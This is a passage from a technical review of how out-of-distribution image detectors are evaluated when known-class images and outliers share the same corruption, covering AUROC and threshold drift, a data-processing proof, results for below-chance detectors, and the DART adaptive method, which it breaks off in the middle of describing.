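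Using only severity 5 keeps the corruptions matched but limits what the test can measure. In the experiments of Lee, Das and colleagues, a network without adaptation misclassified 76.7% of the TinyImageNet-C images at this level. If the network can't recognise most of the known classes, a low AUROC may only mean that the images have lost too much detail. The detector might still work in light fog.

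The gradual design of Wu and colleagues includes milder conditions. A complete sequence for one corruption includes severities 1 to 4 twice and severity 5 once, so the average severity is about 2.8. Results from this design are therefore not directly comparable with those at severity 5, even for the same pair of datasets.

### Current practice and what to report

Researchers still combine different designs within one paper. In August, Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation*, paired CIFAR-10-C with outliers from CIFAR-100-C, so both sets were corrupted. They also paired it with pure Gaussian noise, MNIST digits and Tiny-ImageNet photographs. These three outlier sets appear to be uncorrupted, since they mention no corruption of them and the names lack the suffix "-C". The same is true of the noise, MNIST and SVHN outliers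 in their ImageNet-C tests.

Lin and colleagues mainly study adaptation, and they measure how many known-class images the model classifies correctly and how many outliers it rejects. Their outlier sets are reasonable for a broad test of whether adaptation still works on unfamiliar input. But success at rejecting clean digits among foggy animals and vehicles may depend little on recognising new classes, so the results on each outlier set should be interpreted separately. The pure noise images raise another difficulty, because adding Gaussian noise to the known-class images makes them more like those outliers.

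To make a matched test reproducible, a paper needs to report at least the following:

- **Images.** The paper should name both datasets, the subset and number of images from each, and the images or classes that the researchers removed. A total such as 2,505 is useful for checking but doesn't identify the images. Lee, Das and colleagues also give results for ImageNet-C with unknown classes in the stream, but don't name the outlier set they used there.
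- **Image processing.** This includes the resizing method, the final size, the order of resizing and corrupting, and the file format in which the researchers saved the results.
- **Corruption.** The paper should give the version of the code, the settings behind each severity level and the random seed.
- **Network.** On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, Lee, Das and colleagues report an error of 18.3% for a network trained with AugMix, a method that improves tolerance of corruption. Two other networks had errors of 43.5% and 48.8%. A detector's AUROC could differ between them for reasons unrelated to its formula.
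- **Test stream.** For anything that adapts, readers need the batch size, the proportion of outliers, the order of the corruptions and whether the model starts afresh after each one.
- **Results.** The paper should state how it treats misclassified known-class images, which version of FPR95 it uses, and whether it averages over corruptions or pools them. It should also give separate results for each corruption and outlier set, with the clean result next to them.

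Releasing the corrupted outliers as files would settle many of these points. Anyone can already download CIFAR-10-C. If researchers could also download the matching outlier sets, they would not have to reconstruct them from a description.

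## What matching the corruption cancels and what it leaves

A matched test applies the same corruption to known-class images and outliers, but the corruption can still affect their scores differently. A simple model shows when the corruption's effect cancels out. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real detector.

Suppose a detector's scores for clean known-class images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $N(0,1)$, and its scores for clean outliers follow $N(2,1)$. Take one random outlier and one random known-class image. The difference between their scores is also normal, with mean 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}=\sqrt{2}$. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

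$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.92,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The threshold that accepts 95% of the known-class images is 1.645, and 36% of the outliers score below it, so FPR95 is 36%.

Now suppose a corruption adds 1.5 to the score of every image that receives it.

| Corrupted images | Known-class mean | Outlier mean | AUROC | FPR95 |
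|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 36% |
| Known-class images only | 1.5 | 2 | 0.64 | 87% |
| Outliers only | 0 | 3.5 | 0.99 | 3% |
| Both | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.92 | 36% |

When both sets are corrupted, the 1.5 cancels out of the difference, and the result is exactly the same as on clean images. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so any corruption that keeps all the images in the same order, such as one that doubles every score, would also leave both metrics unchanged.

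### When the two sets respond differently

Real corruptions may raise the two sets of scores by different amounts. Let $b_K$ be the average rise for known-class images and $b_O$ the average rise for outliers, and let $\sigma_K$ and $\sigma_O$ be the standard deviations after corruption. If the scores stay normal,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2 + b_O - b_K}{\sqrt{\sigma_K^2 + \sigma_O^2}}\right).$$

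Matching guarantees that both sets receive the same corruption, but it doesn't guarantee that $b_O = b_K$ or that the spread stays the same.

| Effect of the shared corruption | Gap between the means | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets rise by 1.5 | 2 | 0.92 |
| The gap shrinks | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| The gap stays the same, but both standard deviations double | 2 | 0.76 |
| Known-class scores rise by 1.5, outlier scores by 2.5 | 3 | 0.98 |
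| Known-class scores rise by 3, outlier scores by 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.36 |

The gap can shrink even when a corruption moves the features of both sets equally far. Suppose a detector measures each image's distance to the nearest class average, and this distance is 1 for a known-class image and 3 for an outlier. The corruption moves each image's features by 4 units, at right angles to the line from the class average. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new distances are $\sqrt{1^2+4^2} \approx 4.1$ and $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, so the gap falls from 2 to 0.9.

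The spread of scores within each set can grow because a corruption doesn't affect every image equally. Fog may cover the object in one image and only the background in another, so scores can move further apart even if both sets' averages rise by the same amount.

Corruption can also affect outliers more than known-class images. *What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?* (2024) compared which areas of a photograph produced strong responses in a network before and after corruption. Photographs of known classes had stronger responses on the object. In outliers that the network had wrongly treated as familiar, the areas of strong response disappeared under the same type and severity of corruption. The paper illustrates this with selected photographs, so the comparison doesn't establish how common the effect is, but it suggests how a shared corruption could widen the gap between known-class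 images and outliers.

Corruption can also raise known-class scores more than outlier scores. Blur changes a photograph of fur more than one of a plain wall, so it might have this effect if the outliers contain more plain surfaces. In the example, AUROC drops below 0.5 once known-class scores rise by over 2 points more than outlier scores. Lee, Yang and colleagues measured below-chance average AUROC for several detectors that use training statistics.

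Corruption doesn't always raise outlier scores, either. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020) applied 22 types of corruption to outliers alone. This was expected to make the outliers easier to detect, but blurring and geometric corruptions increased the Mahalanobis detector's false positive rate about fivefold when the outliers came from ImageNet or VOC12, another photograph collection. With the same detector and corruptions, the rate fell modestly for MNIST digits and a set of internet photographs.

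Readers can't tell from a matched test's AUROC alone whether corruption raised the known-class scores, lowered the outlier scores or spread out both sets of scores. They could if the paper also reported the mean and standard deviation of the scores for each set, clean and corrupted.

### Why the best possible detector cannot improve

A particular detector may do better or worse after a shared corruption, but the best possible detector can't do better. One can prove this with the ROC curve, which plots the share of outliers a detector flags against the share of known-class images it wrongly flags (the false-alarm rate) at every threshold. The best attainable curve gives the highest share of detected outliers at each false-alarm rate.

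Let $C(x,u)$ be the corrupted version of image $x$, where $u$ stands for everything random about the corruption, such as the shape of a fog cloud. Both sets use the same $C$ and the same probabilities for $u$. Take any score $S$ designed for corrupted images, and define a score for clean images that corrupts them first:

$$S'(x) = S(C(x,u)).$$

The proof then takes four steps:

1. For a clean known-class image, $S'$ passes an ordinary corrupted known-class image to $S$. The scores $S'$ gives to clean known-class images therefore have the same distribution as the scores $S$ gives to corrupted ones.
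2. The same is true of the outliers, because $S'$ corrupts them in the same way.
3. An ROC curve depends only on these two score distributions, so $S'$ has exactly the same curve on clean images as $S$ has on corrupted images.
4. Any curve that is attainable on corrupted images is therefore attainable on clean ones. The best curve on clean images is at least as high at every point, and so is the best AUROC.

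For example, suppose a detector can only check whether a digit is visible. In clear weather, it finds one in 80% of outliers and 10% of known-class images. Fog hides each digit with probability one half, so these shares fall to 40% and 5%. With ties counted as half, AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.68. Someone with the clear photographs could reproduce the foggy result by tossing a coin for each visible digit and ignoring it on tails, but someone with only the foggy photographs couldn't recover the hidden digits.

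Statisticians call this result the data-processing inequality. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) proves a general version using the same idea, that anyone with the original data can add the noise and then proceed as if they had only the noisy data. The proof covers finite sets, which is enough here because a digital image has finitely many pixels and possible colours.

The proof holds even if the corruption varies from image to image. For example, fog could be thicker on darker photographs, as long as its thickness depends only on the photograph and not on the set it belongs to. The severity can also be random, but both sets need the same probabilities. If 80% of outliers but 20% of known-class images received severity 5, the severity would help to identify the outliers.

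An exactly reversible corruption, such as turning every photograph into a colour negative, leaves the best achievable ROC curve unchanged. A detector trained on ordinary photographs might still do badly on the negatives, so a large drop in AUROC doesn't show how much information about the classes the corruption has destroyed.

### Why a fixed detector can improve

The proof compares the best detector on clean images with the best on corrupted images. Reproducing the corrupted result on clean images requires replacing $S$ with $S'$, which adds a corruption step. The proof doesn't apply to a test of a fixed detector, because that test uses $S$ on both clean and corrupted images. Van Rooyen shows that the inequality also holds for some restricted sets of decision rules, if each rule for noisy data has a "noise first" counterpart among the rules allowed for the original data. A set containing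 only one fixed detector usually fails this condition.

*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) distinguishes adding noise to a communication channel's output, which never makes the channel more useful, from altering its input, which can. A fixed detector is like a channel from images to scores, and corruption alters its input.

The Gaussian example shows how this could improve detection. Suppose the outliers' unfamiliar classes raise their scores by 2, but their unusually vivid colours lower them by 1.5. The remaining gap of 0.5 gives an AUROC of 0.64. If a shared corruption removes only the colour difference, the gap returns to 2 and AUROC rises to 0.92. The corruption adds no information about the classes, and a better detector could have ignored the colours on the clean photographs.

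Lee, Yang and colleagues found such an improvement on an ImageNet network. The average AUROC of GradNorm, a detector based on the size of the network's gradients, rose from 0.573 on clean images to 0.774 on corrupted ones. By the argument above, anyone could get 0.774 on clean images by corrupting them before running GradNorm. The rise therefore shows that GradNorm used the clean images poorly, not that corruption made the outliers inherently easier to recognise.

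### Why corrupting only one set escapes the proof

The first two steps of the proof apply the same procedure to every image without knowing whether it is a known-class image or an outlier. If a test corrupts only the outliers, reproducing it from clean images would require knowing which images are outliers, which is what the detector is supposed to determine.

*Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) restates a theorem which implies that the best curve for one pair of distributions is at least as high everywhere as the best curve for another pair exactly when a single random procedure converts the first pair into the second. One-sided corruption uses two procedures, since it changes one set and leaves the other alone, so it can make even identical sets distinguishable.

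In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) compared clean CIFAR-10 images with corrupted images from CIFAR-10-C. Both sets show the same ten classes, so neither contained outliers under the label rule. Maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 0.706 in separating the two sets, and their own detector reached 0.780.

To check a matched test, a researcher can randomly split the known-class images into two halves, process one half with the code for known-class images and the other with the code for outliers, and calculate AUROC between them. Any fixed detector should score about 0.5. A clearly different result would mean that the two pieces of code don't apply the same corruption.

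### How a fixed threshold drifts

A detector in use needs a threshold, and a common method sets it on clean known-class images so that the detector accepts 95% of them. In the Gaussian example, that threshold is 1.645. After a corruption adds 1.5 to every score, known-class scores follow $N(1.5,1)$, and the share that the detector wrongly rejects is

$$1 - \Phi(1.645 - 1.5) = 0.44.$$

The false-alarm rate has risen from 5% to 44%, although AUROC is still 0.92. The detector also catches more outliers, 97% instead of 64%, but this may not make up for the extra false alarms if outliers are rare. In a set of 10,000 photographs with 100 outliers, it would catch 33 more outliers and raise about 3,900 more false alarms.

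If a corruption instead lowers every score by 1.5, the detector rejects fewer than 0.1% of known-class images but accepts 87% of outliers. Real corruptions could plausibly shift scores in either direction. In its tests of networks with random weights, *ImageNet-OOD* found that detectors tended to score blurry ImageNet-C photographs as outliers and noisy ones as known. If trained networks respond in the same way, a detector with a fixed threshold could flag too many blurry images as outliers and too few noisy ones.

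FPR95 doesn't measure this drift if the researcher resets the threshold after each corruption. Lee, Yang and colleagues reset it for every batch of 100 known-class images and 100 outliers, then averaged the results over 100 batches. This measures how well the detector separates the two sets within a batch, but resetting the threshold requires knowing which images belong to known classes, information a deployed system doesn't have.

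Setting the threshold on outliers instead would avoid drift only if outlier scores stayed the same. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) simulated such a case, using scores that are higher for known-class images. The known-class mean fell from 5.5 to 5 while the outlier mean stayed at −5, and each group had a standard deviation of 4. A threshold that accepts 5% of outliers still does so after the change, but it accepts fewer known-class images, about 80% instead of 84%. In a matched test both sets of scores can move, so neither is a fixed reference for the threshold.

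The false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold can also change without any corruption. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that a single threshold produces different false-alarm rates for different known classes. If a street camera starts to record more of the classes with high rates, its overall rate goes up.

To measure drift, a researcher can set the threshold on clean known-class images and keep it fixed for all corruptions. The results should then include both the share of known-class images the detector rejects and the share of outliers it accepts, because either number alone could improve just from all the scores moving in one direction.

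### Pooling different corruptions

A similar problem arises when researchers calculate one AUROC for images with different corruptions. Suppose one corruption leaves all scores unchanged and another adds 4 to both sets. Each corruption gives an AUROC of 0.92 on its own, so their average is also 0.92. If half of each set receives each corruption, pooling the images creates four equally common kinds of pair:

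| Known-class image | Outlier | Probability that the outlier scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| First corruption, mean 0 | First corruption, mean 2 | 0.92 |
| Second corruption, mean 4 | Second corruption, mean 6 | 0.92 |
| First corruption, mean 0 | Second corruption, mean 6 | almost 1 |
| Second corruption, mean 4 | First corruption, mean 2 | 0.08 |

The average of these probabilities is 0.73. FPR95 worsens from 36% to 62%, because a threshold high enough to accept 95% of all known-class images also accepts almost every outlier with the first corruption.

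The loss can be larger with more corruptions. With 15, only one pair in 15 would contain images with the same corruption. If the corruptions moved the scores very far apart, the order of scores in the remaining pairs would depend almost entirely on which corruption each image had received, and those pairs would average 0.5. The detector's pooled AUROC would be about 0.53, even if its AUROC was 0.92 on each corruption.

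Real corruptions don't necessarily have such a strong effect. When Lee, Yang and colleagues mixed all 15 corruption types in each batch, ODIN reached an AUROC of 0.922 with a ResNet-50 network. They don't name the outlier set for this experiment, but when they tested each type separately, ODIN's average AUROC was at most 0.937 on any of their five outlier sets. Mixing the types therefore lowered its AUROC by at most 0.015 relative to those averages, so the different corruptions probably didn't shift ODIN's scores by very different amounts.

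Averaging the AUROCs for each corruption measures how well the detector separates known-class images from outliers within each corruption. Pooling the scores across corruptions is more informative when the detector must use one threshold in all conditions, provided that the mixture of corruptions resembles those conditions.

### Differences the datasets already had

A matched test equalises only the corruption the researcher adds. Suppose that, in the Gaussian example, 1.2 points of the original gap of 2 come from the new classes and 0.8 from a difference in sharpness between the two datasets. AUROC is 0.92 on clean images and remains 0.92 after a shared corruption adds 1.5 to every score. If the datasets were equally sharp, AUROC would be 0.80 in both tests.

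The shared corruption might also reduce the difference in sharpness. If a heavy blur removed that difference completely but left the class difference intact, AUROC would fall from 0.92 to 0.80. The detector would appear worse at recognising new classes, although it had only lost a clue from image quality.

Matching the corruption can leave differences in framing, as well as earlier resizing and compression flaws. Adding fog to tightly cropped SVHN digits and to CIFAR photographs doesn't change how either dataset frames its subjects.

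*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) provides evidence that information about an image's source survives shared corruption. In its experiments, networks had to identify which of three large web collections a photograph came from, where guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The researchers then repeated the task after applying the same corruption to all three collections.

| Corruption on all collections | Accuracy, milder version | Accuracy, stronger version |
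|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 77.3% (standard deviation 0.2) | 75.1% (standard deviation 0.3) |
| Gaussian blur | 80.9% (radius 3) | 78.1% (radius 5) |
| Reduced resolution | 78.4% (64 × 64 pixels) | 68.4% (32 × 32 pixels) |

Even at 32 × 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images, the networks identified an image's source more than twice as often as guessing would. They learned from images labelled with their source, which outlier detectors normally don't, so the experiment shows that the clues are still available but not how much a particular detector relies on them.

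Researchers disagree about which clues networks use to identify an image's source dataset. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* argues that low-level traces aren't the main explanation, because noise and blur should have disrupted them. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) repeated the task and found that networks with very different designs made similar mistakes, which suggests that they used the same clue. Its controlled experiments traced that clue to differences in resolution, not image content.

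The disagreement affects how to interpret a matched test. If images can be traced to their source by resolution, a detector could score well by responding to an artefact that the shared corruption didn't remove. If they can be traced by content, some of the difference may be legitimate, since outliers are supposed to show different things. But content also includes backgrounds and composition, which can differ even between photographs of the same class.

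Choosing datasets with a similar origin reduces the problem. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) pairs CIFAR-10-C with corrupted versions of both CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The comparison with CIFAR-100 is probably better controlled. On clean images, Tack and colleagues' smoothness score separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN much better than from CIFAR-100.

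Researchers could calculate the same score on the corrupted sets, separately for each corruption. An AUROC far from 0.5 would reveal a low-level difference that the matching had not removed. An AUROC near 0.5 would be less conclusive, because the score measures only local variation in brightness and colour and would miss many differences in framing.

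## How fixed detectors perform when both sets are corrupted

In their matched test, Lee, Yang and colleagues included 17 fixed detectors, which don't adjust to the test images. They ran each one on clean and corrupted images. For ImageNet they used RegNetY-16GF, a large convolutional network. For CIFAR-100 they used WideResNet-40-2, a smaller network trained with AugMix to tolerate corruption. The table gives AUROC for seven of the detectors, averaged over five outlier sets. The matched results are also averaged over the 15 corruption types.

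| Detector | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, matched | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.869 | 0.728 | 0.753 | 0.616 |
| Energy | 0.855 | 0.761 | 0.768 | 0.643 |
| ODIN | 0.819 | 0.800 | 0.695 | 0.645 |
| GradNorm | 0.573 | 0.774 | 0.436 | 0.507 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.759 | 0.378 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| ViM | 0.876 | 0.303 | 0.756 | 0.629 |
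| Mahalanobis, last feature layer | 0.806 | 0.263 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

On ImageNet, the four detectors with the highest AUROCs on clean images all scored below plain softmax when known-class images and outliers carried the same corruptions. All four rely on stored statistics of the training features. The best of them on clean images was the relative Mahalanobis detector, which compares an image's distance from the nearest class with its distance from the training data as a whole. Its AUROC fell from 0.910 to 0.507, close to chance. ODIN ranked twelfth of the 17 detectors on clean images but first on corrupted ones.

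The CIFAR-100 results are more uniform. Every detector except GradNorm lost AUROC under corruption, and those 16 finished between 0.592 and 0.684.

### Detectors that use the classifier's output

Softmax and energy did worse on corrupted images on both benchmarks. On ImageNet, the share of outliers that softmax accepted at the FPR95 threshold rose from 44.6% to 71.6%, and energy's rose from 38.3% to 68.9%. A likely reason is that corruption lowers the classifier's confidence on known-class images, so their scores move closer to those of the outliers, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm this.

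Corruption didn't consistently favour either score. With RegNetY, softmax was slightly better than energy on clean images and worse on corrupted ones. When Lee, Yang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet tests with ResNet-50, another convolutional network, energy was better on clean images (0.896 to 0.844) and softmax was better on corrupted ones (0.617 to 0.608).

The effect of corruption on GradNorm also depends on the network. Its AUROC rose with RegNetY but fell from 0.871 to 0.764 with ResNet-50. The two networks' corrupted results are almost the same, while their clean results differ by 0.3, so the unusual result is GradNorm's failure on clean images with RegNetY, where it scored only 0.342 on the ImageNet-O outliers. Corruption seems to have removed or outweighed whatever caused that failure.

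Under corruption, ODIN's score barely changed with RegNetY but rose from 0.732 to 0.865 with ResNet-50. The clean ResNet-50 score is suspiciously low. On clean iNaturalist outliers, ODIN scored 0.511, while plain softmax scored 0.917. ODIN used the same size of pixel change for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which may have suited ResNet-50 badly. If so, much of the apparent benefit of corruption comes from the low clean score.

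For the fixed detectors, the paper reports averages over the 15 corruption types and no separate result for each type. Its ResNet-50 experiment with mixed batches gives a partial view:

| Detector | Clean and Gaussian noise | Gaussian noise and snow | Snow and JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.674 | 0.625 | 0.682 |
| Energy | 0.768 | 0.698 | 0.668 |
| GradNorm | 0.835 | 0.819 | 0.795 |
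| ODIN | 0.777 | 0.835 | 0.974 |

The mixture of snow and JPEG compression was the easiest of the three for ODIN and the hardest for energy, so no corruption can be called mild or severe for detectors in general. Because mixing corruptions itself affects AUROC, these numbers also don't isolate the effect of any single corruption.

### Why some detectors score below chance

On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector had a matched AUROC of 0.263, so it gave a corrupted known-class image a higher outlier score than an outlier with the same corruption about 74% of the time. Its FPR95 was 97.8%, compared with 95% for guessing.

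With ResNet-50 and iNaturalist outliers, ViM's AUROC averaged 0.086 over the 15 corruption types. A few unusual corruptions can't explain an average this low. If even three types had given an AUROC of 0.5 or more, the average would have been at least 3 × 0.5 / 15 = 0.10. ViM must therefore have scored below chance on at least 13 of the 15.

Lee, Yang and colleagues suggest that statistics from clean training images may no longer match the test images after corruption. This mismatch could reverse a detector's ranking of known-class images and outliers. Suppose a detector scores each image by a single feature's distance from 0, the average for clean training photographs of dogs. Clean test photographs of dogs lie near 0 and clean house numbers near 3, so the detector separates them well. If fog moves the dogs to about 6 and the house numbers to about 4, the detector ranks the foggy dogs as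 more unusual than the foggy house numbers, because it still measures distance from 0.

The AUROCs show that the ranking reversed. The paper doesn't report the average distances for each set, so it is only an inference that corruption moved known-class images further from the clean reference than it moved outliers. *ImageNet-OOD* partly supports this inference. In its plots of detector scores, the corrupted images of ImageNet-C generally looked more outlier-like than clean images of new classes. The plots don't show what happens when the outliers are corrupted too.

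ReAct and NNGuide also use training data, but neither fell below chance on ImageNet. ReAct, which uses the data mainly to decide where to cap large feature values, went from 0.707 to 0.640. NNGuide, which combines similarity to the training images with the classifier's confidence, went from 0.701 to 0.711. Using training data is therefore not enough to reverse the ranking. The detectors with the lowest scores depend more directly on how far an image's features lie from the clean training features.

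### Checking the explanation on other networks

Clean reference points are not enough to cause the reversal, since the next table shows that in some cases a detector uses them and no reversal appears. Each cell gives the average AUROC on clean images, followed by the average in the matched test. ViT-Tiny and Swin-T are small transformers, networks that compare different parts of an image with one another. The version of the Mahalanobis detector in the last column first rescales every feature list to the same length.

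| Network and known data | Nearest neighbours | ViM | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY, ImageNet | 0.759 → 0.378 | 0.876 → 0.303 | 0.806 → 0.263 | 0.905 → 0.620 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.881 → 0.588 | 0.876 → 0.210 | 0.890 → 0.222 | 0.929 → 0.759 |
| WideResNet with AugMix, CIFAR-100 | 0.812 → 0.654 | 0.756 → 0.629 | 0.700 → 0.592 | 0.755 → 0.633 |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | 0.796 → 0.568 | 0.851 → 0.588 | 0.356 → 0.324 | 0.871 → 0.663 |
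| Swin-T, CIFAR-100 | 0.885 → 0.649 | 0.663 → 0.458 | 0.411 → 0.331 | 0.915 → 0.698 |

With the AugMix-trained network, all four detectors got worse but stayed above chance on average. They may have stayed above chance because AugMix trains the network on altered versions of its training images, which could teach it to give similar features to a clean photograph and a corrupted copy. Corruption would then move known-class images less far from the clean reference.

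The comparison can't establish whether AugMix prevents the reversal, because the ImageNet and CIFAR-100 tests also differ in network design, image size and outlier sets. Testing the same WideResNet, trained with and without AugMix, on the same images would settle the question. If AugMix does prevent the reversal, the performance of ViM and the Mahalanobis detector should fall much further without it.

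With the transformers, the Mahalanobis detector scored below chance even on clean images (0.356 with ViT-Tiny and 0.411 with Swin-T). Corruption lowered both scores further, but it can't have caused them to fall below chance. Under corruption, ViM fell from above chance to below it with Swin-T, but not with ViT-Tiny.

Lee, Yang and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network that learns to match images with text. That comparison includes no detector that measures distance from the training data, so it isn't evidence for or against the explanation.

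The length of an image's feature vector may account for part of the reversal. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction but have lengths of 5 and 10, and dividing each by its length turns both into (0.6, 0.8). According to *Mahalanobis++* (2025), variation in this length makes the ordinary Mahalanobis detector less reliable because it doesn't match the variation implied by the method's Gaussian assumptions. The paper found large differences between networks even on clean images. On the NINCO outlier set, the detector's false positive rate was 58.2% with one network and 31.3% with another of similar quality.

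Rescaling the features greatly improved the Mahalanobis detector in the matched tests too, raising its AUROC from 0.263 to 0.620 with RegNetY and from 0.222 to 0.759 with ResNet-50. It also improved the detector on the clean transformers, where AUROC rose from 0.356 to 0.871 with ViT-Tiny.

But length can't be the only cause, because the nearest-neighbour detector in these experiments also used rescaled features and still fell to 0.378 with RegNetY. Corruption must therefore also have changed the direction of the features, bringing outliers closer to the stored training images than known-class images were. The same detector stayed above chance with ResNet-50, at 0.588, so the size of this effect depends on the network.

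### Which layers lose separation

The Mahalanobis detector in these tables uses only the last features before the classifier's output. Earlier layers respond mostly to edges and textures, and later ones to objects. Lee, Yang and colleagues used the DART score to measure how well known-class images and outliers remained separated at different depths of the CIFAR-100 network. The score compares an image's distances to an estimated known-class average and an estimated outlier average.

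Gaussian noise reduced the separation between known-class images and LSUN outliers most in the late layers, while defocus blur reduced it most in the early layers. The paper's appendix covers all 15 corruptions with Textures as the outliers, and the pattern is similar. Gaussian and impulse noise reduced the separation more in deeper layers, while motion blur and brightness changes reduced it more in earlier ones.

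The blur result makes sense because blur removes edges and fine texture but often leaves large shapes visible. The noise result is harder to explain, since noise changes the small patterns that early layers respond to. One possible explanation is that, because both sets contain the noise in a matched test, it may change their early features by similar amounts and leave the two sets separate there. The noise could then interfere with object recognition in later layers. The layer measurements alone don't test this explanation.

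An early layer may also separate the datasets by differences in fine detail that existed before the noise was added, rather than by class.

No single layer performed reliably across corruption types. On the Textures test, the last of the network's three main blocks performed best, but its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.258 across those types. Averaging the scores from several layers reduced this to 0.166 and gave a higher mean AUROC than any layer alone.

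Combining layers doesn't protect a fixed detector if it still relies on clean references. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector fell from 0.869 to 0.364 on ImageNet with RegNetY, and from 0.864 to 0.610 on CIFAR-100. The drop may have been larger because the detector learned its layer weights using images with tiny pixel changes chosen to mislead the classifier, in place of real outliers. That training could make it flag a familiar object because its pixels have changed, which is a mistake when both sets are corrupted.

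### The direction that still separates the two sets

A detector that performs far below chance still provides information. Multiplying ViM's score by −1 changes every AUROC $A$ to $1-A$, so its average on corrupted images with ResNet-50 rises from 0.210 to 0.790, well above softmax's 0.617. In clear conditions, however, the reversal would lower ViM's AUROC from 0.876 to 0.124, so one would have to know when to apply it.

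Lee, Yang and colleagues looked for a better way to separate the corrupted sets by using the true labels. Let $D_I$ be the known-class test images, $D_O$ the outliers and $f(x)$ the features of image $x$. They calculated the average features of each set and the difference between the averages:

$$\mathbf{p}_I = \frac{1}{|D_I|}\sum_{x \in D_I} f(x), \qquad \mathbf{p}_O = \frac{1}{|D_O|}\sum_{x \in D_O} f(x), \qquad \mathbf{a} = \mathbf{p}_I - \mathbf{p}_O.$$

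The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is called the *oracle direction* because computing it requires knowing which images are outliers, which is what a detector is supposed to find out. Features whose averages differ most between the two sets influence it most, and features with equal averages have no effect on it.

With both averages available, one can score an image by comparing its distance $d_I$ to the known-class average with its distance $d_O$ to the outlier average:

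$$S_{\text{oracle}}(x) = \frac{d_I}{d_I + d_O}.$$

In the fog example, the averages are now 6 for dogs and 4 for house numbers. A dog at 5.8 is 0.2 from the dog average and 1.8 from the house-number average, so it scores 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. A house number at 4.3 scores 1.7 / 2 = 0.85. These same features led to errors before, but the averages now reflect the fog.

This score had a high AUROC on both clean and corrupted ImageNet images, and plots of the features along the oracle direction show two distinct groups under the corruptions that the paper illustrates. Most fixed detectors therefore missed a lot of usable information. For ViM and the Mahalanobis detector on ImageNet, the decision rule seems to be a bigger problem than the loss of detail in the photographs.

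Such a direction can separate the two sets very well by combining small differences across many features. Suppose a network has 2,048 independent features, and the two sets' averages differ by 0.1 standard deviations in each. A single feature would give an AUROC of 0.53. Along the direction that combines them all, the gap is 0.1 × √2048 ≈ 4.5 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC above 0.99. Real features are correlated, so the gain would be smaller.

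The oracle has an unfair advantage, however, because it scores the same images that went into its averages. With 10,000 images in each set and 2,048 independent features of pure noise, this procedure would give an AUROC of about 0.67 on those images and 0.5 on new ones. Calculating the averages on half of each set and testing on the other half would remove the advantage. This advantage probably isn't the main reason for the high scores, since DART reached 0.891 on corrupted ImageNet images using averages estimated from unlabelled test images.

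A more serious limitation is that the oracle uses dataset labels. It can exploit any difference between the datasets that remains after matching, so its success doesn't show that the network can still recognise an unfamiliar class. Researchers could check this by computing a direction in the same way between two datasets that show the same classes. A high AUROC there would mean that differences in how people collected the photographs are enough to separate the datasets.

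The oracle also uses information about which outliers to expect. A direction that separates foggy dogs from foggy house numbers might not separate them from foggy textures, and a fixed detector has to handle both. The fixed detector is therefore at a disadvantage both because its reference points come from clean images and because it lacks information about the outliers. To separate these two causes, a researcher could recalculate the Mahalanobis detector's class averages and covariance from corrupted training images, without using any outliers. If AUROC recovered, the clean reference points would have been the main cause.

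## Detectors and models that adapt during the test

The oracle direction came from the true labels of the test images, but unlabelled test images are also useful. When known-class images and outliers share a corruption, both groups move, and a batch that contains both shows where they now lie. A detector that can find the two groups can measure distances from them instead of from the clean training images.

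Some detectors adapt during the test without changing the network. Test-time adaptation updates the network itself, usually to classify corrupted known-class images more accurately. That aim can conflict with recognising outliers.

### How DART tracks the two groups

DART, from Lee, Yang and colleagues, estimates the two averages behind the oracle direction, known as *prototypes*. To form the groups without labels, it splits a list of scores with Otsu's method, a technique from image processing. This method tries every threshold $\tau$ and keeps the one that minimises the variance within the two resulting groups,

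$$\omega_0(\tau)\,\sigma_0^2(\tau) + \omega_1(\tau)\,\sigma_1^2(\tau),$$

where $\omega_0$ and $\omega_1$ are the shares of images in each group and $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ are the variances of their scores.

DART works as follows:

1. In the first batch, it splits the images by their top softmax probability. It provisionally labels the confident images as known and the rest as outliers.
2. It averages the features of each group to get the prototypes $\bar{\mathbf{p}}_I$ and $\bar{\mathbf{p}}_O$.
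3. In the next batch, it measures each image's distance $d_I$ to the known-class prototype and $d_O$ to the outlier prototype. The outlier score is $d_I/(d_I+d_O)$, the same formula as for the oracle.
4. It splits these scores with Otsu's method, drops images unusually far from their own prototype, and averages the features of the remaining images in each group. These averages are $\hat{\mathbf{p}}_I$ and $\hat{\mathbf{p}}_O$.
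5. It moves each prototype part of the way towards the new average,
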